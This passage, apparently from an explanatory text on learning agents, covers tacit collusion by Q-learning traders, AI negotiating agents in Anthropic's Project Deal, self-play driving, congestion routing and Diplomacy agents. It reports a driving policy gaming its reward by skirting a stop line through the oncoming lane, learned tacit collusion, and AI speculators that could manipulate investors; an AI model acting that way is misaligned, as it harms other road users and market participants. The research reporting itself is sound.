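The market also includes "information-insensitive" investors, who ignore the news. They might be pension funds hedging a risk or individuals following price charts. They buy when the price is below v̄ and sell when it is above, so their total demand is z = −ξ(p − v̄). A larger ξ means a stronger presence. The market maker chooses the price that minimises

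E[ (y + z)² + θ(p − v)² | y ].

The first term is the cost of holding whatever the other participants leave over, and the second is a penalty for pricing errors. The main experiments used ξ = 500 and θ = 0.1. With these values, the insensitive investors absorb nearly every order, and λ is about 1/500, or 0.002, as in the example above.

Each learner chooses its order based on the asset's current value and the previous period's price and value. With 31 possible prices and 10 possible values, there are 31 × 10 × 10 = 3,100 states. Each learner chooses from 15 order sizes, so it keeps 46,500 Q-values. It has no information about the other learner or how the market maker sets prices. The market maker adapts too, re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods.

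Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and stopped each one only when no learner's preferred orders had changed for a million periods. This took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, or about eight months to 1,600 years at one trade a second, day and night. Like the pricing algorithms, these trading algorithms would therefore have to train in a simulator, as hedge funds' algorithms often do according to Dou and colleagues. They might then stop colluding when they trade against an unfamiliar rival.

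### A learned price trigger

With two learners and very little noise, the profit index averaged about 0.75, where 0 is the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 1 is a perfect cartel. The learners earned about 10% more than competing traders would, and even a perfect cartel of two would earn only 12.5% more than competing traders.

Economic theory offers one way to sustain such profits. Traders hold back as long as prices respond moderately to news. If a price moves too far, they conclude that someone probably traded hard, and they all trade hard for a while. The Q-learners arrived at something similar without working out what anyone else had done:

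1. Early in training, the learners order at random. Large orders earn the most against random opponents, so their Q-values rise.
2. As exploration fades, all the learners place large orders. Prices then absorb most of the news, profits fall, and the Q-values of large orders fall too.
3. In states where the last price moved only moderately, small orders eventually look better. Small orders keep the next price move moderate, so these states keep recurring and the habit strengthens.
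4. In states where the last price moved a lot, large orders are still the best choice because the other learner also places them. A big price move therefore sets off a spell of hard trading.

Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected noise order after training. The learners did not react when it was 0.25% of a learner's average order. Noise orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all increased order sizes in the next period by about the same amount, as one would expect from a trigger. The reaction was much weaker a period later. Dou and colleagues also forced one learner to trade harder for a single period. It gained at the other's expense, but then both traded hard and earned less than usual.

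When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the learners' memory, the profit index fell to zero, which is good evidence that the extra profit depended on reacting to past prices. It is less clear that the learners had found a true equilibrium. Dou and colleagues report that no small change to a learner's policy would raise its profit, but a test of small changes might miss profitable deviations that take several periods, like those Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found in the pricing market.

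The trigger was also the main mechanism only when noise trading was very low, with a standard deviation of noise orders below about 3 units. The formulas above imply that a learner's typical order was more than 100 units, so noise had to be no more than a few percent of informed trading.

### Strategies abandoned after bad luck

When Dou and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise to 100 units, a learner could tell little from the last price about what the other had done, and the trigger disappeared. The learners still earned more than competing traders would.

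The cause was a bias in how the agents learned. Suppose one learner orders 125 units of the $101 share, and the other is choosing between 125 and 167. The larger order earns more on average. But if noise traders buy 100 units in the same period, the price rises by an extra $0.20, which reduces the profit on the larger order more.

| Order | Average profit | If noise traders buy 100 | If noise traders sell 100 |
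|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | $62.50 | $37.50 | $87.50 |
| 167 | $69.40 | $36.10 | $102.80 |

After a run of bad luck, the learner's estimate for the large order falls and it stops placing such orders, so it rarely finds out that the estimate is too low. If good luck pushes the estimate too high, the learner keeps placing large orders and the estimate returns to the correct average. Luck affects the results of large orders more, so learners are more likely to abandon them, and they all benefit from each other's excessive caution.

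Dou and colleagues repeated the forced deviation in this market. The learner that traded more aggressively gained and the other lost, but both returned to their usual orders in the next period. A trader who understood the situation could therefore have kept trading aggressively without being punished. The learners stay cautious because they rarely test their mistaken beliefs, much as in a self-confirming equilibrium.

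The same thing happened at both noise levels when there were few insensitive investors (ξ = 5). The paper's explanation is that the market maker then concentrates on working out the true value, so informed traders have to be more cautious to protect their advantage, and the price becomes less useful to them for monitoring each other.

Dou and colleagues call the price trigger collusion through "artificial intelligence" and the learning bias collusion through "artificial stupidity". The two respond differently to changes in the market:

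| | Price trigger | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Where it appears | Little noise and many insensitive investors | Much noise or few insensitive investors |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Effect of a higher discount factor | More collusion | Little change |
| Effect of more informed traders | Less collusion, from four traders upwards | Less collusion |
| Response to a rival's large order | Both trade hard | None |

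The discount factor matters mainly for the trigger, because the learning bias involves no punishment.

The bias persisted across a broad range of learning and exploration rates, but it may depend on using a simple algorithm. A trader that knows the price, the asset's value and roughly how much its orders move the price, which trading firms routinely estimate, can calculate what every other order would have earned. In the pricing simulations, this kind of calculation brought prices back to the competitive level. Dou and colleagues reply that methods based on a model of the market can fail if the model is wrong.

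### Who loses?

With ξ = 500, the average profits per period were roughly as follows. The market maker broke even each time.

| Standard deviation of noise | Each learner | Insensitive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | −108 | 0 |
| 100 | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | 54.5 | 16 | −125 |

Most of these losses come from dealing with better-informed traders, whether or not those traders collude. By the formulas above, two competing traders would earn about 49 each, so collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108 in the first row.

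Collusion also makes prices less accurate. Two informed traders move the price two thirds of the way to the true value when they compete, but only half of the way when they act as a cartel. If the learners' orders are proportional to the news, an index of 0.75 implies that the price moves about 58% of the way, which leaves a gap a quarter larger than under competition.

Both mechanisms also reduce liquidity as the profit index rises. Dou and colleagues measure liquidity by how little a noise order changes the market maker's inventory. When there are many insensitive investors, the change is tiny in absolute terms because they absorb almost all of the order, but liquidity still falls as the index rises.

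### Is this collusion?

Dou and colleagues define collusion by agents' behavior rather than their intent. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that colluding means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing, while Dou and colleagues' abstract rules out any agreement, communication or intent.

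Holding back is ordinary behaviour. Kyle's single informed trader does it with nobody to collude with, and competing traders do it too. "Collusion" therefore has to mean restraint beyond what each trader would choose in a one-shot equilibrium. The price trigger produces that restraint through something that works like a threat, so the term has some justification. It fits the learning bias less well, since the learners are mistaken about what would earn more. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that Calvano and colleagues might not count the bias as collusion, but argue that it matters as much because it has largely the same effects on profits and prices.

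The distinction would be hard to apply to a real market. Dou and colleagues can calculate the competitive order because they know the value given to their learners. A regulator who sees a small order usually can't tell whether the trader was holding back or just had weak information.

There is evidence that human dealers have colluded in real markets. In 1994, William Christie and Paul Schultz found that Nasdaq dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many heavily traded shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The evidence on learning algorithms is more indirect. Dou and colleagues note that US regulators have approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and they cite a 2024 study in which AI-driven strategies earned money mainly from retail investors who follow price charts. Neither the approval nor the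 study shows that algorithms have colluded in a live market.

### Market makers that learn

Market makers face a dilemma closer to that of the kettle shops. They earn the spread, the gap between their selling and buying prices. They all gain from wide spreads, but customers go to whoever offers the best price.

A wide spread can arise without collusion, because some customers know more than the market maker. Suppose an asset is worth $90 or $110 with equal probability, 40% of customers know which, and the rest buy or sell at random. If a customer wants to buy, the asset is 70% likely to be worth $110, so the market maker must charge 0.7 × 110 + 0.3 × 90 = $104 to break even. By the same reasoning, it can pay only $96 when buying, which makes the competitive spread $8.

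Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo trained Q-learning market makers in a market of this kind. The algorithms learned to protect themselves against informed customers, but they also charged more than the competitive price. This markup shrank when there were more market makers, and tended to be smaller when informed customers were a greater threat. Dou and colleagues describe these algorithms as stateless, so they can't respond to a rival's past prices and the markup can't depend on punishing rivals.

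Rama Cont and Wei Xiong found a similar result with deep reinforcement learning. Their dealers competed for orders without sharing information, and the spreads still settled above the competitive level.

Real dealers also have different goals. Nelson Vadori and colleagues at J.P. Morgan gave agents in a currency-trading simulator different mixtures of goals, such as profit, market share and completing a large order. The dealers learned to manage risk both by trading it away and by adjusting their prices to attract orders that would reduce their holdings. Such a simulator can show how one group's goals affect another's, but only if its designers have chosen realistic goals.

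### Could learning traders make markets unstable?

Markets can also become unstable when traders fail to cooperate. Suppose two funds hold the same bond. If both keep it, each gets 10. If one sells first, it gets 8 and the other gets 3. If both rush to sell, each gets 5. This is a stag hunt, so a fund that expects the other to sell does better by selling too. Algorithms that learned from similar data might all start selling at the same signal.

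The Bank of England warned about both instability and collusion in a 2024 speech by Jonathan Hall, an external member of the committee that watches for risks to the UK financial system. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he said that trading algorithms might make markets react more alike and become less resilient, or might learn that they could profit by amplifying a shock. In October 2025, however, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

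The Bank has since started testing the possibility. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes scenario analysis and simulations that focus on herding, where traders mirror each other and make a sell-off worse.

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech that the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) summarises his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, the committee's assessment of financial stability also considered what might happen if many AI agents respond to similar information, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026). These warnings are about possible events rather than a crisis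 that learning traders have already caused.

*How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes newer research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators that plan could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. For example, the speculators could buy early, wait for the rising price to attract these investors, and then sell to them. The insensitive investors in the earlier model instead trade against price moves, which helps keep prices stable.

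### Learning to barter

Trade in goods is a mixed-interest game too, because both sides gain from a deal but disagree about its terms. Suppose an apple grower and a banana grower each get 1 point for eating their own kind of fruit and 4 for the other kind. If they swap one apple for one banana, each gains 3. If the price is two apples for one banana, the apple grower gains 2 and the banana grower gains 7. Both gain at either price, but the apple grower prefers the first and the banana grower prefers the second.

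In a 2022 DeepMind study, Michael Johanson and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learners could discover this kind of exchange. Their agents moved around a simulated world, gathered fruit, offered to swap it without being given a price, and ate what they preferred. Changes in supply and demand moved the agents' production, consumption and prices in the directions that basic economics predicts.

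When different fruits were plentiful in different places, local prices diverged. Some agents then learned to work as merchants, profiting by carrying fruit from where it was cheap to where it was expensive. This selfish strategy also helped growers in both regions to trade.

However, the researchers had built bartering into the world as an action, and whether trade emerged depended on details such as the rewards, the kinds of offers available and the agents' neural networks. The study shows that learners can find sensible prices when the rules already support exchange, but not that they would invent a market or keep their promises if the rules let them cheat.

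### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used language models to trade real possessions. For one week, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each had a Claude agent with a $100 budget. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone.

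The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants didn't know which version was real until they had completed a survey about the results. The real one was an all-Opus market, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants then brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

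In the mixed markets, people with Opus closed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. Opus sold 44 items in one mixed market that Haiku sold in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. In an analysis of all 782 deals, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these are substantial differences. But the completed deals weren't a random sample, so the estimates could partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities.

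A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. If the seller would have accepted $30 and the buyer would have paid $70, both deals would have created $40 of value. Opus would have won $35 of it for the seller, and Haiku only $8. A better negotiator can therefore benefit the person it represents without increasing the total value of the trade.

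The participants did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or how much buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with.

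The agents did not learn from their trades. The participants were volunteers trading with their colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make the market especially competitive. Participants exchanged goods only after the all-Opus market. The comparison between stronger and weaker models relies on the mixed markets, where agents negotiated over real possessions but nobody carried out the deals.

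## How do learning agents share roads?

Drivers affect each other in two main ways. At a merge or junction, a few drivers who can watch and respond to each other settle within seconds who goes first. Across a city, thousands of drivers choose routes, usually without knowing who else will take them, and each adds a little to the others' delay.

### What the reward pays for

Designers of driving agents usually define the reward as a weighted sum of separate rewards for progress, comfort and safety. The weights affect what kind of game the cars play. In the earlier merge example, a smaller crash penalty changed the game from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, and giving each car the sum of both cars' rewards made them a team.

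In 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye pointed out that a very large crash penalty makes learning difficult. If a policy crashes once in a million trips and an ordinary trip earns about 1 point, the penalty must be around a million points to noticeably affect the average return. The variance of the return is then about 10⁻⁶ × (10⁶)², or a million, so the agent needs a huge number of trips to learn which actions helped. The team therefore had the agent learn only its "desires", such as which cars to let in, and left the exact path to a planner with fixed safety rules.

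Human drivers differ in how much weight they put on others' rewards. In 2019, Wilko Schwarting and colleagues estimated this weight, called social value orientation, from how drivers' cars moved. For example, a driver who gives up 1 second to save a merging car 3 seconds must value the other driver's time at least a third as much as their own, an orientation angle of at least 18°. These estimates reduced the error in predicting drivers' paths by 25%. But a driver may also leave a gap out of fear of a crash, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on the rewards assumed for safety and comfort.

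### Learning to drive by self-play

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human data. Their simulator, Apple's GIGAFLOW, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One policy controls all of them, from pedestrians to truck drivers. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine. The team estimates that training costs under $5 per million km, which puts the full run below $8,000.

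The reward has nine terms, including progress towards a goal, collisions, comfort, staying in lane and stopping at red lights. Each agent gets its own random weights for these terms, which the others cannot see. Some agents drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. In the simulator, up to 5% of agents are also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% brake at random moments. This variety discourages agents from relying on others to behave exactly as they do.

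The policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks. On one of them, Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the team judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In long simulations where every car used the policy and put safety first, a car averaged over 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but they share the road with all kinds of drivers and have to see the traffic for themselves, while the simulated cars got each other's positions and speeds directly from the simulator.

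The benchmarks do not test the policy against people who can react naturally. Waymax's other cars follow paths recorded from human drivers, but a formula controls their speed. The scores show that the policy can cope with unfamiliar traffic, but they are weaker evidence of whether people could predict what it would do.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy on real roads. Their networks were a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and trained for far less simulated time. They scored about 30 out of 100 on the main CARLA benchmark, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93.

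They also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that should give way. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of cases. Hiding the line that marks where to give way changed the result only once. The agents had learned to avoid each other but had not learned who had priority. Any consistent habit works when all the cars are driven by copies of the same agent, but a person on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait.

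Some failures came directly from the rewards. The simulator penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only their own lane, so the policy sometimes drove around it through the oncoming lane. The collision penalty was C(1 + 0.1v), where v is speed in metres per second and each car had its own C between 0 and 1. At 10 m/s, a car with C = 1 lost 2 points in a crash, eight times the reward for reaching a waypoint, while a car with C = 0.1 lost 0.2, less than the reward for one waypoint.

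Cars with C below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of random pairs of cars would include one. The other car's C made little difference, so careful drivers had limited ability to protect themselves from careless ones.

### Fitting in with human traffic

A small amount of human data can make self-play policies more compatible with people. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave agents 1 point for reaching their destination and deducted 1 for colliding or leaving the road. They compared pure self-play with a version that also penalised agents for straying from a model built from 30 minutes of human driving. Both versions trained for about 63 simulated years. The table also includes a system that learned mainly by imitating 52 days of human driving.

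| Training | At-fault collisions among recorded drivers | Off-road among recorded drivers | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Imitation of 52 days of human data | 1.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

The human data reduced collisions but made the cars leave the road more often. Pure self-play agents finished in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for agents trained with human data, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. The pure self-play agents cut through narrow gaps, and 23% of their at-fault collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 2% for agents trained with human data.

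The recorded drivers repeat what they did on the day, so they cannot brake for a car that cuts in or take a gap that another driver opens. The test therefore can't show how people would adapt to the policy, or whether they would take advantage of its caution. On the 200 hardest scenes, the policies that used human data still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of cases. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how well the results would carry over to real roads.

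Other recent work addresses practical obstacles. *Pictura* (2026) points out that few on-board sensors, if any, could supply the exact information that GIGAFLOW's agents receive, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains agents from images instead. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city through self-play on the city's map, without recordings of local drivers. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the company PlusAI, describes the method as a way to prepare autonomous trucks for rare combinations of events.

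### When a new road makes every trip longer

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, either through A or through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End get congested, and each takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it. The roads from Start to B and from A to End always take 45 minutes. In equilibrium, the drivers split evenly and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

The city now opens a free link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it needs only 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so others follow. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, the road from Start to A takes 40 minutes, which is less than the 45 minutes from Start to B. The same is true of the road from B to End. Everyone therefore uses both congested roads and the link, and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

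This is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. The link would hardly help even if someone could assign the routes. Under the best plan, the 500 drivers sent over the link take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 take 67.5, for an average of 64.7. The price of anarchy is therefore about 1.24. *D3C* (2020) found that agents following the gradient of their own travel time reached the bad equilibrium in such a network, while agents that could learn to compromise got close to the best average.

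Route choice of this kind is a potential game, so drivers who switch one at a time to quicker routes will reach an equilibrium. Q-learners, however, may never settle there. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) simulated 100 drivers in a Braess network where a trip takes 2 units of time in equilibrium and 1.5 at best. Each driver kept one estimate per route, updated only the route it had just used, and chose a route at random 1% of the time.

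The average travel time often cycled, dropping suddenly and then creeping back towards 2. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to delays in learning. While everyone crowds onto the link, the drivers' estimates for the other routes are out of date, and those routes can start to look better. Many drivers then switch at about the same time, which makes the link quick again, and drivers gradually rediscover it.

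Trips were shortest when all the drivers learned fast, with a learning rate of about 0.6 to 0.8. But if everyone else used 0.6, a single driver did best with about 0.01, because slow learning averages out the noise that fast learners create. If everyone else learned slowly, a single driver did better by learning fast. So when each driver's designer could choose a learning rate, no single rate shared by all drivers was an equilibrium.

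Information about travel times on other routes created a similar conflict. Drivers who had it did better, but when everyone had it, the cycles faded and the average trip became longer. Carissimo and colleagues suggest that a traffic authority might slow access to this information. In a real city, slower access could also keep drivers from avoiding accidents and roadworks, which the model leaves out.

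They call the shorter trips collusion because all the drivers do better than in the one-shot equilibrium. When shops collude, customers pay higher prices, but the drivers have no customers who could be made worse off.

### Tests on city maps

*RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulator in which modelled commuters and learning cars choose routes each day. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) builds on it with 29 real road networks and realistic demand patterns. In the main test, modelled human drivers first spent 200 simulated days learning their routes. Then 40% of them switched to automated cars, which trained for 6,000 days while the remaining drivers kept their habits.

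The test compared four learning algorithms in three towns. The next table gives average travel times in minutes. The first column of times covers all drivers before the switch, and the others cover only the automated cars.

| Town | Before the switch | Best learning algorithm | Fastest route on empty roads | Random route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.12 | 3.01 | 3.58 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.92 | 2.76 | 3.04 |
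| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.55 | 4.37 | 4.81 |

Learning improved on the original human travel times only in St. Arnoult, the smallest case, and there only in two of one algorithm's three runs. In every town, a car did better by taking the route that would be fastest on empty roads.

A fleet's time savings can come entirely from longer trips for other drivers. When the automated cars in St. Arnoult followed this simple rule, their average travel time fell from 3.15 to 3.01 minutes, while the human drivers' average rose to about 3.25. The overall average stayed at 3.15. The modelled human drivers could not change their routes in response, as real drivers might have.

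In a smaller study, *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and Varga (2025) replaced a third of drivers with Q-learning cars and gave the cars different goals, including selfish, altruistic and malicious ones. The cars cut their travel times by up to 5%. Whenever they served their own interests, they had shorter travel times than the human drivers. The human drivers' times rose or fell depending on the cars' goal.

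Training such cars for a real city would be difficult. Six thousand days of commuting is over 16 years, so the cars would have to learn mostly in simulation. But Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions Can Harm Urban Traffic*, argue that no accurate model of human route choice exists, and that learning on live roads could destabilise traffic.

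### One owner with many cars

A company that routes many cars has different incentives from a single driver because its cars delay each other. Suppose one company controls 1,600 of the 4,000 cars in the Braess network with the free link, and the other 2,400 drivers always use the link. The company minimises its cars' average travel time by sending 500 of them over the link and 550 along each of the old routes.

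| Group | Number of cars | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent drivers | 2,400 | 69 minutes |
| Company cars using the link | 500 | 69 minutes |
| Company cars using the old routes | 1,100 | 79.5 minutes |

The company's average travel time falls from 80 minutes to 76.2, but independent drivers gain much more. Passengers on the old routes could save more than ten minutes by leaving the fleet, so the company would have to rotate them between routes or compensate them. The fleet helps other drivers here, whereas in St. Arnoult it gained at their expense. The effect of common ownership therefore depends on the roads as well as the fleet's goal.

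### A few cars that smooth the flow

Traffic jams can form without any obstacle. In an experiment published in 2008, Japanese researchers asked 22 drivers to go around a 230-metre circle at a steady speed. Small variations grew as each driver reacted a little late to the car in front, until waves of stopping traffic travelled backwards around the circle.

In their Flow project, Cathy Wu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to this problem in simulation. On a ring with 22 cars, a single learning car could remove the waves by driving steadily and letting the gap ahead absorb changes in speed. Across several road layouts, learned controllers raised average speed by at least 40% when 5% to 10% of cars were automated.

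The learning cars were designed to cooperate, since their reward depended on the speed of all the traffic. A car on a ring road also benefits more easily from helping others, because a traffic wave that starts behind it eventually comes round to it. On a motorway, most of the benefit goes to the drivers behind.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers in a one-lane simulation that replayed speeds recorded on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. With 4% of cars automated, the controllers cut fuel use by over 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves.

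*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes a large road test based on the same idea, in which the CIRCLES research consortium drove 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 during the morning rush hour for five days in November 2022. The team tested both learned and hand-designed controllers, and almost 300 roadside cameras recorded the traffic. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) found that even one car with a hand-designed controller, in one of four lanes, could reduce swings in speed.

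In a 2025 post on the Berkeley AI Research blog, members of the team reported a trend towards 15% to 20% lower energy use around the cars with learned controllers, but said the exact effect was hard to measure. Researchers can't rerun the same motorway traffic without the automated cars, as they could in a simulation. The team members also explained that the training penalised fuel use by the human drivers behind, so that the automated car would not save its own fuel at their expense.

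The owner of a car that smooths traffic therefore faces a public goods problem. Suppose keeping a larger gap, which other cars may cut into, costs the owner 5 cents in lost time and saves each of 20 drivers behind 1 cent of fuel. The group gains 15 cents, but the owner loses 5. A research team can accept that loss, but private owners might need a payment or a rule to make them keep the gap.

### Why traffic lights are different

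Traffic lights have no interests of their own, and one authority usually controls them all, so it can give them a common goal, such as reducing total delay. Their actions can still conflict if the designer rewards each light only for keeping its own queue short, because a light may then send cars into a junction that is already full. The authority can fix this by making neighbouring lights share a reward. Variable speed limit controllers can similarly be given a common goal, and *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports on learned controllers on a real road.

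Road users still have competing interests. If 30 cars are waiting on a main road and 3 on a side street, each extra second of green for the main road saves 30 car-seconds of waiting there and adds 3 on the side street. Lights that minimise total delay may therefore keep drivers on the side street waiting for a long time, unless the authority sets a maximum wait or gives more weight to long delays.

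## What have Diplomacy and other multi-player games shown?

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe before the First World War. Each player starts with three or four centres and one unit, an army or a fleet, for each centre. The first to hold 18 centres wins. Before each round of moves, players negotiate in private. They then write down an order for each unit and reveal all the orders at once. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water, or support another unit, even another player's.

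All units in Diplomacy are equally strong, so an attack fails unless it has more support than the defence. A player with three or four units usually needs a neighbour's help to make early gains. But promises are not binding, so a player who has promised to support an ally's attack can instead march into the province the ally has just left.

If nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule gives player i a share of Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ², where C is a player's number of centres. If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the top two score 42% and 27%. If each had taken one more centre from the third player, they would have scored 47% and 32%, and the third player would have dropped from 15% to 6%. As in Matching, the scores always add up to the same total, but two players can gain together at the others' expense.

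### Why playing safe does not work

In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a minimax policy guarantees at least a tie on average. With a third player, it may guarantee nothing useful. Suppose three players share a prize of 6 points, and each secretly names one of the others. If two players name each other, they get 3 points each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets 2.

Three players who each name another at random average 2 points each. If two of them agree in advance to name each other, the third gets 0 whatever it does. Every policy therefore guarantees the same minimum, 0, so the minimax rule gives a player no reason to prefer one policy over another and does not help it find the ally it needs.

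No alliance is secure either. If players could also bargain over the split, the player left out could offer one of the allies 4 of the 6 points to switch sides.

### Self-play and foreign conventions

The first deep-learning Diplomacy agents, from 2019 onwards, imitated recorded human games. They played "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and can show their intentions only through their moves. SearchBot, from 2020, improved on imitation by looking one turn ahead.

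Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. A player with 17 units and about 26 possible orders for each has roughly 10²⁴ possible actions in a turn, far too many to compare. DORA therefore works with a shortlist:

1. A policy network proposes plausible actions for each player. The algorithm also tries small local changes to the best ones.
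2. A low-regret algorithm computes an approximate equilibrium of a one-turn game with these actions. A value network supplies the payoffs by estimating how good each resulting position is for each player.
3. The agents play the equilibrium policies, with occasional random moves, and both networks train on the results.

DORA's method is close to Nash-Q, but uses neural networks instead of tables. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. But an agent trained specifically to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time.

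With seven players, an agent's results depended on which other agents were playing. The table shows the average score of one agent against six copies of another. If all seven were equally strong, each would average 14.3%.

| One agent | Six opponents | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
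| Self-play agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA scored low against SearchBot, but SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA, so DORA's low score does not mean that it played badly in general. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that separate training runs reached different equilibria. For example, two allies can take a province if the first attacks and the second supports, or the other way round, but they fail if both attack or both support. Each arrangement works in a group that is used to it, but an outsider who is used to the other one fails. The pricing algorithms in an earlier section failed in the same way when they met unfamiliar rivals.

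The agent trained first on human games and then by self-play did very well against SearchBot. Starting from human games seems to have kept it near an equilibrium that agents trained on human data also play.

### Staying close to human play

A method called piKL, which Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps an agent near human habits while still letting it improve on them. It starts from an anchor policy τᵢ that imitates people, and assumes that each player i maximises

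uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

The first term is the player's expected reward, and the second penalises it for moving away from human play. If the other players' policies are fixed and Qᵢ(a) is the expected reward of action a, the best policy is

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ).

Suppose people in some position support an ally 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and attacking has an expected score of 0.25 compared with 0.20 for supporting. With λ = 1, the formula gives attacking a probability of 21%, almost the human rate. The probability rises to 29% with λ = 0.1 and 97% with λ = 0.01.

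*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) built this idea into self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus. People differ in how far they follow habit, so the algorithm draws each player's λ at random from a range of values when it predicts their moves. Diplodocus chooses its own moves with a very small λ, so it mostly maximises its score while predicting that others will play like people.

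The team tested two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. The table also includes BRBot, an agent trained to play a best response to the imitation policy. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of opponents and the starting country.

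| Player | Average score | Games | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4 | 50 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% ± 6 | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4 | 50 | 3 |
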